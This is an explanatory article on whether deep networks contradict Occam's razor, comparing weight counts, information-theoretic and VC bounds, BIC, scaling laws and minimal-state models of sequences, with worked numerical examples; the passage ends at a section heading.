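# Occam's razor in deep learning: information in the weights versus number of parameters

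## Why networks with more weights than data challenge Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler of two explanations. In machine learning, it usually means that if two models fit the same data, the simpler one will tend to predict new data better. Neural networks seem to break this rule. A network often has many more weights than training examples, which makes it very complex by the traditional measure of counting weights, yet it predicts new data well.

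A neural network is a function that passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps to produce an output, such as the label "frog". The weights are the adjustable numbers in those multiplications and additions. For a given architecture (the arrangement of the layers), the weights fully determine the function. The number of weights, written d, is the model's dimension or parameter count. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the errors on a training set D of n examples. It usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

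Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on new examples from the same source, which researchers estimate with examples they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, so a network with no training errors and 14% test error has a gap of 14 percentage points. An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit the training set exactly, so it can easily reach low training error. The size of its generalisation gap still needs explaining.

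The expectation that many parameters should mean a large gap comes from curve fitting. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten points, and between noisy points it tends to swing wildly. As the University of Oxford's article *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor* retells it, Enrico Fermi once dismissed a four-parameter calculation of Freeman Dyson's by recalling John von Neumann's remark that four parameters suffice to fit an elephant. Networks do not follow the pattern. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared 2,160 networks that all labelled their training images perfectly. Few of them overfitted badly, and a network with the maximum number of weights had the smallest gap. (Double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow, is a related finding.)

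### "Simple" needs a measure

Whether any of this contradicts Occam's razor depends on what "simple" means, which the razor doesn't define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simplicity* distinguishes the number and conciseness of a theory's principles from the number of kinds of things it postulates. Neither helps much in comparing two networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. William of Ockham's own rule doesn't settle the question either. Shalizi's note *Occam's Razor* (2016) points out that his rule was about multiplying entities, and that the modern preference for simpler theories is a different principle.

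How complicated even a short formula looks can depend on the range of inputs. Novak and colleagues compare x³ sin x with x. Over the whole number line, x³ sin x looks far more complicated, but between −0.01 and 0.01 it is almost indistinguishable from the constant 0, while x is still a sloping line. Similarly, a network with a million weights might compute a simple function on the inputs it actually receives, and counting its weights would not reveal that.

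### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, reported the experiment that did most to make the problem pressing. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They first trained standard networks on the real labels. Then they replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same architectures again, with the same optimiser and settings. Random labels have no relation to the images, so there was no pattern for the networks to learn.

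It did not stall. The results below are for training without regularisers, the techniques that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
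| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The small Inception network has about 33 weights for every training image. The gap between its training and test accuracy is 14 points on real labels and 90 points on random ones, where its test accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, test error rose steadily towards 90% while training error stayed at zero. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

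The two Inception runs used the same architecture, number of weights and training procedure. Any explanation of the small gap on real labels that relies only on these would also imply a small gap on random labels, which is false. Much of the existing theory had this flaw. For example, Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in a class can match random labels, averaged over many random labellings. If a class can match nearly all of them, its complexity is close to the maximum and the resulting limit on test error is trivial. The table also poses a problem for any ranking by weight count, since the three-layer fully connected network has more weights than Inception and fits its data equally well, but its test accuracy on real labels is 33 points lower.

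Regularisers do not make the older account fit the evidence. Random cropping of images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's accuracy on real labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Inception also fitted random labels with the weight penalty on, although AlexNet with the penalty failed to converge on them.

Some of this was less surprising than its reception suggests. Zhang and colleagues credit Neyshabur and co-authors with arguing in 2014, also from experiments, that network size is not the main limit on capacity. They also prove that a two-layer network can fit any labelling of n examples with only 2n weights plus one for each input coordinate. The experiment added evidence that ordinary training finds such fits easily. It didn't establish whether a network trained on real labels memorises them in the same way. But it implies that a useful measure of simplicity must give different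 values for networks trained on real and random labels, so the measure must depend on how training changed the weights. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these networks are simple.

### Bits, entropy and divergence

Information theory offers units for such a measure. Four quantities are enough to start with.

- A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely; naming one of eight equally likely boxes takes 3 bits.
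- Entropy, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), is the average number of bits needed to report the outcome of X; a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X; hearing whether a fair die landed odd or even gives 1 bit about the face.
- KL divergence, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/P(x)), is the extra code length paid for describing draws from Q with a code built for P; describing fair coin flips with the ideal code for the 90% coin costs 0.74 extra bits per flip.

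Measuring information in bits already separates the two Inception runs to some extent. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits. Anyone with the images and the trained network could recover all the labels, so the weights must hold at least that much information about them. A network trained on the real labels could hold far less, because an image largely determines its own label.

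### The Occam bound

The classic theorem linking description length to prediction comes from *Occam's razor* (Blumer et al., 1987). It states that an efficient procedure for finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations is also an efficient learning algorithm, meaning that its rule will probably be approximately correct on new cases. The version below follows *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) and assumes only that the n training examples are drawn independently from one source.

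A prefix-free code gives each possible rule its own string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If rule h has a string of length L(h), the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all rules is at most 1, by Kraft's inequality.

If a rule is chosen before anyone sees the data, its training error is an average over n independent trials, like the share of heads in n coin flips. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average falls below the rule's true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). But training uses the data to choose among many rules, and one with a high true error might have a low training error by luck.

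The union bound deals with the search: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Fix a total allowance for failure, δ, say 5%. Give each rule the share δ·2^(−L) of it, so that rules with short codes get large shares. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives

t = √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ].

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule at once has a generalisation gap of at most its own t, including the rule training selects.

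For a rule that makes no training errors there is a sharper form. A rule with true error ε labels all n examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting this equal to the same share gives

test error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 50,000 examples, δ = 5% and a rule of 1,000 bits, the square-root form limits the gap to 8.3 points, while the sharper form limits test error to 1.4%. Writing out each of Inception's 1,649,402 weights as a 32-bit number makes L about 53 million, and the square-root form then gives a limit of about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 100%. The 166,000 bits that random labels require give a limit of 230% in the sharper form, which is consistent with the 90% error that Zhang and colleagues observed. A useful limit for a network trained on real labels would require a much shorter description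 of the network than the list of its weights.

The code must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. Otherwise one could wait for the random labels, take the network that had memorised them, and assign it the one-bit string "0". The formula would then put its test error below 0.01%, when the true figure is 90%. The proof fails here because the network's share of δ was not set in advance. Any code fixed beforehand is valid. Wilson (2025) stresses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the code need not reflect how the model was trained or even include the true rule, and that a poor choice only makes the bound loose. Langford's tutorial also covers the PAC-Bayes bound, which replaces code length with a KL divergence and so handles real-valued weights.

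Researchers dispute how much this has to do with simplicity. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, points out that the proof works because there are few short strings. He imagines numbering all rules and searching only those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. Most of these rules are enormous programs, but there are only about n/ln n of them, so the union bound still gives a good guarantee. Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, similarly hold that the 1987 paper is not really about Occam's razor.

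Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, agree that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules are more likely to be true, but they defend preferring them on practical grounds. A small set of rules is useful only if it contains one that fits, and without inside knowledge of the problem nobody would expect to find it among Shalizi's primes. Starting with the shortest descriptions and working up requires less knowledge. This seems a fair reply, but it depends heavily on the language used to describe the rules, since a different language makes different rules short. Averaged over every conceivable target, no preference among rules beats guessing, so a measure of simplicity can help only if it suits the problems people actually pose.

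### The competing measures

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a further difficulty that is specific to deep learning. The classical proofs are about the simplicity of whole classes of models, but recent accounts of neural networks rely on the simplicity of individual models and lack a comparable proof. The main candidate measures of simplicity also count different things.

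- Parameter counting takes the number of weights, d, as the measure, so that a larger network is a more complex one whatever it has learned.
- Minimal-state induction counts states, the summaries of past inputs that suffice for predicting the future, and chooses the model that accounts for the data with the fewest.
- The information view asks how many bits the trained weights reveal about the training set, and treats d as no more than a ceiling on that number.
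- Norm-based accounts measure the overall size of the weights, for example the square root of the sum of their squares, so that a very large network with small weights can count as simple.
- Accounts of a built-in preference use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, and hold that network architectures favour functions with short programs even before training.
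- A last group of theorists denies that good learning needs little information at all, because on some tasks an accurate model has to memorise individual examples.

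## The case for counting parameters

The case for counting parameters rests on mathematical proofs as well as an analogy with polynomials. Under certain assumptions, the number of adjustable weights provably determines how much data a learner needs and how much better a larger model must fit to justify choosing it.

### How many labellings a network can produce

The Occam bound gives each rule its own share of the allowance for failure. A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, more than any list of codes can cover. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by treating two functions as different only if their outputs differ on a given finite set of inputs. There are 2^100 ways to sort a hundred images into two classes, and their bound depends on how many of these an architecture can produce as its weights vary.

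An architecture shatters a set of points if, for every way of sorting the points into two classes, some choice of weights produces that sorting. Its VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, a straight line that divides a plane has three parameters (two coefficients and a threshold). It can shatter the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points. With a square, for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So V is 3, the same as the number of parameters.

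Once the number of points m exceeds the VC dimension V, the architecture can produce at most (em/V)^V labellings. For a line and 100 points, this limit is about 744,000, out of 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings. Applying a version of the union bound to this much shorter list then limits the generalisation gap for every choice of weights at once.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied this to networks of threshold units, which output +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The first unit can label the m inputs in a limited number of ways. Each labeling determines what the next unit receives, so the numbers of possible labelings multiply from unit to unit. A single unit's VC dimension equals its number of weights. For a network with N units and d weights in total, V is therefore at most 2d log₂(eN).

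They derived a sufficient sample size from this. If a network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its training examples, and there are at least (32d/ε) ln(32N/ε) of them, its error on new examples is almost certainly below ε. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was certainly too large and that the logarithm might be unnecessary. Without these, the number of examples needed is roughly the number of weights divided by the tolerated error, d/ε. For 90% accuracy, this means ten examples per weight. Bernard Widrow had already suggested this as a rule of thumb, and they wrote that it seemed to work fairly well in practice. For a network with 1,000 weights, 50 units and a tolerated error of 10%, the theorem gives about 3.1 million examples and the rule gives 10,000.

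The count can also leave out weights that training sets to zero. Baum and Haussler proved nearly the same guarantee with d as the number of non-zero weights, though the logarithm is somewhat larger. So counting parameters doesn't have to penalise a large architecture if training sets most of its weights to zero.

Modern networks mostly use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, showed that depth matters for these. The largest VC dimension of a network with d weights in k layers lies between

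c · dk log(d/k) and C · dk log d,

where c and C are constants. For any realistic depth, the two limits differ only by a constant factor. Depth makes no such difference for threshold units, whose VC dimension grows as d log d. Weights near the input also contribute more to the upper bound than weights near the output.

V can exceed d because one real-valued weight can store many labels. Bartlett and colleagues prove their lower bound with a network that stores an arbitrary table of labels, encoding each row as the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the weight for the relevant row, and the later layers extract its digits a few at a time until they reach the right column. More layers allow more digits per weight, so even in this theory the number of weights alone does not determine how much they can store.

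### What the lower bounds prove

The results so far give a number of examples that is enough for learning. In one sense, no learning method can succeed with fewer, and this is the stronger part of the case for counting parameters.

Suppose the architecture can shatter a set of V points. One of them turns up with probability 1 − 4ε, the other V − 1 share the remaining 4ε equally, and coin flips decide the labels of these rare points. Some choice of weights fits any labels the coins produce, because the architecture shatters the set. But a learner can only guess the label of a rare point it hasn't seen, and it will be wrong half the time. To bring its error down to ε, it must have seen about half of the rare points. Since only a fraction 4ε of the examples are rare, this takes at least about (V − 1)/(8ε) examples.

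The rigorous version of the lower bound on the number of training examples is (V − 1)/(32ε), which *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) credits to Ehrenfeucht and co-authors. It applies to any learner that must reach an error of at most ε with 99% confidence, for ε up to 1/8. Hanneke also found a method that needs only a constant factor more examples than the lower bound, by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) still cites the lower bound as the standard one for cases where some rule in the class fits perfectly.

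Baum and Haussler showed that V is at least roughly d for large threshold networks with one hidden layer. A learner that has to succeed on every possible source of data therefore needs about d/ε examples, and that number is sufficient up to a logarithmic factor, so their rule is close to exact for such a learner.

The condition that the learner must succeed on "every possible source" matters because the proof needs only one source on which the learner fails with fewer examples, as *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) makes explicit in its own version. The proof doesn't show that a learner needs this many examples for photographs or speech.

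### The penalty for each extra parameter

Statisticians reached a similar conclusion by a route that doesn't involve a worst case. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, compares models by the probability each gives to the observed data D, averaged over its possible weights w:

p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw.

Here p(w) is the prior, the distribution over weights fixed before seeing the data. A model with many weights can fit well at its best setting ŵ but still have a low average, because most of its settings fit badly.

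The Laplace approximation estimates this integral by treating the peak around ŵ as a bell curve. Near the peak, the log-likelihood falls off quadratically:

ln p(D|w) ≈ ln p(D|ŵ) − (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ J (w − ŵ).

J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the fit to an average example worsens as the weights move away from ŵ. Integrating the bell curve over d weights gives a factor of (2π/n)^(d/2), divided by the square root of the determinant of J. Taking logarithms and dropping everything that doesn't grow with n leaves

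ln p(D) ≈ ln p(D|ŵ) − (d/2) ln n.

With n examples, the data determine each weight to within a range proportional to 1/√n, so each of the d weights adds ½ ln n to the penalty. Multiplying the penalized log-likelihood by −2 gives the usual form, BIC = d ln n − 2 ln p(D|ŵ), where lower is better.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces BIC's d ln n penalty with 2d, so the penalty per parameter doesn't grow with the amount of data. According to *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), BIC selects the true model as the amount of data goes to infinity, if that model is among the candidates, while AIC suits cases where it isn't. Both criteria depend on counting the parameters correctly.

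Suppose we have 100 data points and are choosing between a polynomial with 4 coefficients and one with 10. The six extra coefficients add 6 ln 100 ≈ 27.6 to BIC, so the larger polynomial has the lower BIC only if twice its gain in log-likelihood exceeds 27.6. The table assumes Gaussian noise, and its last row uses the standard large-sample approximation for coefficients that have no real effect.

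| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Added penalty for six coefficients | 12 | 27.6 |
| Log-likelihood must rise by more than | 6 | 13.8 |
| Sum of squared errors must fall by more than | 11% | 24% |
| Chance that six useless coefficients pass | about 6% | about 0.01% |

This is a sensible way to choose a polynomial, and it guards against wild swings between noisy points.

### Where the argument stops

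The same formulas give absurd answers for the small Inception network from the random-label experiment, which has 1.65 million weights. Baum and Haussler's rule implies that the network would need about 11.6 million training examples to reach its test error of 14.25% on real labels, about 230 times the 50,000 it had. This comparison is rough because the rule is for two classes and threshold units. BIC does even worse, ranking uniform guessing among the ten classes far above a network that labels 86% of new images correctly. Guessing uses no parameters and has a BIC of about 230,000, while the network's BIC would be about 17.8 million even if it gave probability 1 to every training label. AIC ranks them the same way.

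The VC results cover the worst possible source of data. The upper bound guarantees a small gap between training and test error when examples are plentiful, but implies nothing when they are scarce. The lower bound relies on isolated points labeled by coin flips, whereas similar photographs tend to have the same label. V also depends only on the architecture, the flaw that the random-label experiment exposed.

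BIC also fails because networks violate the assumptions used to derive it. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the parameters must be identifiable, meaning that different weights always give different functions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite, so that the fit worsens in every direction away from the best weights. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network. Doubling all the weights into a hidden unit, including its threshold, and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. Other positive factors work too, so the best weights form a continuous curve along which the likelihood is constant. More data won't narrow the range of plausible weights in that direction, so the penalty of ½ ln n isn't justified there.

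*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) therefore calls it a "serious mathematical error" to reject deep networks on the basis of BIC. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) notes that in models of this kind, a learning coefficient that is typically smaller than d/2 replaces d/2 in the penalty. The polynomial example is unaffected, since different coefficients give different polynomials and 100 distinct points are more than enough to determine the ten coefficients.

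The approximation also has practical problems. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that it heavily penalises models with many parameters even when the functions they represent are simple. Its value can also change when the same model is written with different parameters. In the experiments of Novak and colleagues, the network that generalised best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. They conjectured that the Laplace approximation fails for such networks, partly because it ignores how quickly the volume of usable weight settings grows with width.

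Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, go further and argue that a network with more parameters can be simpler. They measure complexity by how many numbers it takes to specify the distribution of a trained network's predictions on N data points, given random starting weights. This count grows as N² for infinitely wide networks and, to a first approximation, as N⁴ for wide but finite ones, so the infinitely wide network is simpler by this measure. The result applies to networks much wider than they are deep, and it describes whole populations of networks, so it doesn't measure what one trained network has learned. But it shows that a reasonable definition of complexity can decrease as weights are added.

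### Parameter count in scaling laws

Developers of language models still count parameters, because the count helps to predict performance. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of data. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. The most common version is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and co-authors introduced in 2022:

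loss ≈ E + A/d^α + B/n^β,

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants are positive. Adding parameters therefore lowers the predicted loss, which is the opposite of what the penalties in BIC and AIC would suggest.

The law is still widely used, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), although the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies between studies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, with both increasing in roughly equal proportion as the computing budget grows. This ratio minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often depart from it. For example, Meta trained LLaMA-3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

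The formula is less reliable than the general trend. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) notes that it doesn't predict the loss of a poorly tuned training run. The fitted constants also depend heavily on which runs are used. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two selections of runs on Wikipedia text gave values of 4.26 million and 239 for A. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) proposes replacing the formula with a neural network that predicts loss from d and n.

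Scaling laws contradict the older theory less than they might seem to. They predict the loss itself, while the VC bounds limit the gap between training and test error. The Chinchilla law also assumes that the model sees each token only once. Each batch is then new to the model, so the training loss is already close to the loss on new data and there is hardly any gap. With 20 or more tokens per parameter, these models also have more data than weights, unlike the image classifiers that made the problem urgent, though neighbouring tokens are far from independent examples.

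A penalty for size can return when developers run short of data and repeat it. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026), a study of models that generate simulated particle collisions, compared the Chinchilla law with versions that add a term for repeated data. The term is zero if the model sees each collision once. Otherwise it grows with the number of repetitions and with the ratio of parameters to unique data, so beyond some size, extra parameters raise the predicted loss.

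## Induction by the smallest number of states

The number of parameters measures how much a model could store. Another approach, with roots in automata theory, control engineering and physics, is to measure how much information about past inputs a model has to keep, and to choose the model that keeps the least. It applies to sequences of inputs that arrive one at a time, such as text or instrument readings.

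Suppose a device reads a stream of 0s and 1s and must report after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It only needs to store the current parity, rather than the whole stream, because a 0 leaves the parity unchanged and a 1 flips it.

The parity is a state, meaning a summary of past inputs that makes the rest of the past irrelevant to predicting the future. Zancato, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *B'MOJO*, write this condition with entropies:

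H(next input | state, whole past) = H(next input | state).

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y, so the equation means that someone who knows the state learns nothing more from the past. The whole past always satisfies this condition, so it is a trivial state. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) compares a model with this state to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything. Minimal-state induction looks for the smallest state that satisfies the condition. The meaning of "smallest" depends on the kind of model, and there are three main versions.

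### Automata: merging histories with the same future

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with k states, one of which is the starting state. A table gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. Each state is marked "accept" or "reject", and the machine's output for a string of symbols is the mark on the state where it ends.

In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out how to find the smallest automaton for any rule. In their method, two histories are equivalent if the rule gives both the same answer after every continuation. For parity, 0110 and 11 are equivalent because both contain two 1s, so any continuation leaves them with the same parity. The histories 1 and 11 are not equivalent, since the rule already gives them different answers.

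Each group of equivalent histories becomes one state. This works because adding the same symbol to two equivalent histories produces two equivalent histories. No correct automaton can have fewer states, because if two histories from different groups led to the same state, the machine would treat them identically from then on and be wrong for some continuation. Any other automaton of the minimum size is the same machine with its states renamed. The theorem also shows that no finite automaton can follow certain rules, such as "accept if there are as many 0s as 1s", which needs a separate state for every possible difference between the two counts.

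Limiting the number of states also limits information. With m symbols and k states, the table has mk entries, each naming one of k states at a cost of log₂ k bits, and the marks take k more bits. The whole machine therefore takes about

mk log₂ k + k bits.

The parity machine has two symbols and two states, so its table takes 4 bits and its marks take 2, for a total of 6. If we fix the number of states beforehand and some automaton of that size classifies 1,000 independent binary strings without error, the Occam bound limits its test error with 95% confidence. The limit is 0.7% for two states and 5.6% for ten. For a hundred states it is 99%, which is too weak to be useful.

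### Linear systems: the rank of a Hankel matrix

Control engineers usually work with numbers rather than symbols. In a linear system the state x is a list of r numbers, which change with the input u and produce the output y:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C x(t).

A, B and C are fixed matrices, and r is the state dimension. An engineer who can see only inputs and outputs wants to know how small r can be.

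B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kalman's 1966 method starts from the system's response to a single pulse. The outputs after the pulse are arranged in a Hankel matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is output number i + j − 1. If the outputs are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, the first three columns begin (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 5). Column j shows how a pulse j steps ago affects the current output and all later ones.

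The third column is the sum of the first two, so a pulse three steps ago has the same effect on the future as a pulse one step ago together with a pulse two steps ago. This resembles the merging of histories in an automaton, except that weighted sums of histories can be equivalent as well as single histories. Every later column is also a sum of earlier ones, so only two columns are independent and the matrix has rank 2.

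The rank is the smallest possible state dimension. If a system has matrices A, B and C and a state of r numbers, its output number i + j − 1 is (C A^(i−1))(A^(j−1) B). Each past pulse can influence the future only through those r numbers, so the rank can't exceed r. Ho and Kalman showed how to construct a system whose state dimension equals the rank, and any two such systems differ only in their state coordinates.

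Noise in real measurements makes all the columns slightly independent and raises the rank, so engineers have to decide which small differences to ignore. Zancato and colleagues note that for linear systems driven by Gaussian noise, engineers can recover the order with standard criteria, even by adding one dimension at a time. For nonlinear systems, the corresponding rank can stay level and then rise again, so a search that stops at the first plateau may stop too early.

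### Random processes: causal states

In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young extended the idea to random processes in a theory called computational mechanics. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up a model called the ε-machine. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the causal states as the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps all the information the past contains about the future.

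The golden mean process is a simple example. It emits 0s and 1s but never two 1s in a row. (The number of permitted sequences of each length is a Fibonacci number, hence the name.) After a 0, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 1 it is always 0. The next symbol depends only on the last one, so there are two causal states, "last symbol 0" and "last symbol 1".

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that causal states predict as well as the entire past, which follows directly from their definition, and that they are the simplest states that do so. If a rival state mixed histories from two causal states, its forecast would blend two different distributions and be less certain than a forecast made knowing which one applies. A rival set of states that predicts equally well can therefore only split causal states into smaller ones, which never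 makes the set simpler. The paper also proves that causal states are unique, in that any rival that predicts as well and is equally simple groups histories in the same way, except for histories with zero probability.

These theorems assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, and that we know its exact probabilities. The minimality result applies to predicting futures of every length, so someone who only needs to predict the next few symbols may need fewer states. A process can also have infinitely many causal states, in which case there is no finite machine to find.

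### How much information a state holds

Shalizi and Crutchfield measure simplicity by the entropy of the states, which they call statistical complexity, rather than by their number. In the golden mean process, half of the visits to "last symbol 0" lead to "last symbol 1", which always leads straight back. The process therefore spends 2/3 of its time in the first state and 1/3 in the second, and its statistical complexity is

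(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

Two equally likely states would hold log₂ 2 = 1 bit. So the tradition of counting states has its own measure of information, on which the number of states sets only an upper limit.

The difference can be much larger in a neural network. A recurrent network feeds the values of its units back into itself at the next step, so these values serve as its state. Suppose a network with 100 units, each stored as a 32-bit number, has learned to track parity. Its state can hold 3,200 bits, but the task requires only one. If we merged the network's 2^3200 possible configurations by the Myhill–Nerode method, two states would remain.

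| System | Room in the state | Information the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a fair coin, one state | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Predicting the golden mean process, two states | 1 bit | 0.918 bits |
| Parity of random bits, two-state automaton | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Parity of random bits, network with 100 units | 3,200 bits | 1 bit |

The last column is a minimum, because a trained network might also store other information about its inputs in the spare units. Counting units would not show whether it did.

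The table includes the fair coin to show that statistical complexity is different from randomness. A long run of coin flips has close to the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, since no program much shorter than the run can reproduce it. But predicting the next flip takes no memory, so the coin's statistical complexity is zero. A process that repeats with period p has a statistical complexity of log₂ p bits, even though it is fully predictable once we know where we are in the cycle.

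The state can also hold more information than the past and future share. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the shared information, or excess entropy, never exceeds the statistical complexity, and for the golden mean process it is much smaller. A third of the symbols are 1s, so an observer with no memory faces 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. Knowing the state reduces the average to 0.667 bits, because the next symbol is a fair coin flip two-thirds of the time and otherwise it is certain. The difference, 0.252 bits, is all the information the past gives about the future in this process, but an ideal predictor has to store 0.918 bits of state to obtain it.

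### Why small automata are hard to find

Myhill and Nerode's method requires the rule's answer for every history and continuation. If we already have an automaton for the rule, a computer can quickly merge the automaton's redundant states. But a learner usually has only a finite sample of labeled strings, so it lacks most of the answers.

When the evidence has gaps, the learner can test only for compatibility, which is weaker than equivalence. Two histories are compatible if no observed continuation separates them. History a may be compatible with b, and b with c, while a and c are incompatible. The learner then has to choose whether to merge b with a or with c, and an early choice can rule out better ones later.

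E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a sample is NP-hard. A fast general method for it would therefore also give fast methods for many problems that have no known ones, such as scheduling and graph colouring. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String*, review a short proof by Zhang that uses graph colouring, the task of giving each point in a network one of K colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In three steps, the proof turns this task into a question about automata.

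1. Treat every point and every line as a symbol. Label the empty string "accept" and each string consisting of a single point "reject".
2. For each line between two points, label the first point followed by the line "accept", and the second point followed by the line "reject".
3. The two points must now lead to different states, because the same continuation gives different answers. The states reached after one symbol therefore act as colours, and an automaton with K + 1 states fits the sample exactly when K colours are enough.

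Finding an automaton close to the smallest is also hard. As Dumitru and colleagues recount, Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that if the smallest consistent automaton has m states, no fast algorithm can guarantee to find one whose number of states is at most m², or any other fixed power of m, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt). *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014), by Chalermsook and co-authors, strengthened this result by showing that, under the same condition, no fast algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for a sample of size n and any ε above zero. A learner can reach a factor proportional to n by memorising all the examples in a branching tree, so in the worst case no fast method can guarantee much better compression than memorisation. The same result rules out fast learning of automata by any method whose output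 must be an automaton.

The form of the data makes little difference to how hard the problem is. Gold's original proof was for a slightly different machine, which has outputs on its transitions. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) gives a new proof for ordinary automata that read only 0s and 1s. Dumitru and colleagues showed that the problem stays hard even when the sample is a complete record of one run, giving the machine's answer after every symbol of a single binary string. An engineer who watches one execution of a program and can't restart it has this kind of record.

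The smallest machine is easy to find for some samples. In 1973, Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yan Barzdin gave a fast method for samples that include every string up to a sufficient length, and other fast methods work when the sample contains the right distinguishing strings for the target. For probabilistic models, *Minimum Probabilistic Finite State Learning Problem on Finite Data Sets* (2015) finds the smallest one by integer programming and gives a reformulation that is faster in practice. The hardness proofs mean that no one can count on being able to find the smallest machine, but they rely on samples built to encode difficult colouring problems, so, as with the VC lower bounds, we can infer little from them about typical data.

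### State at run time, weights from training

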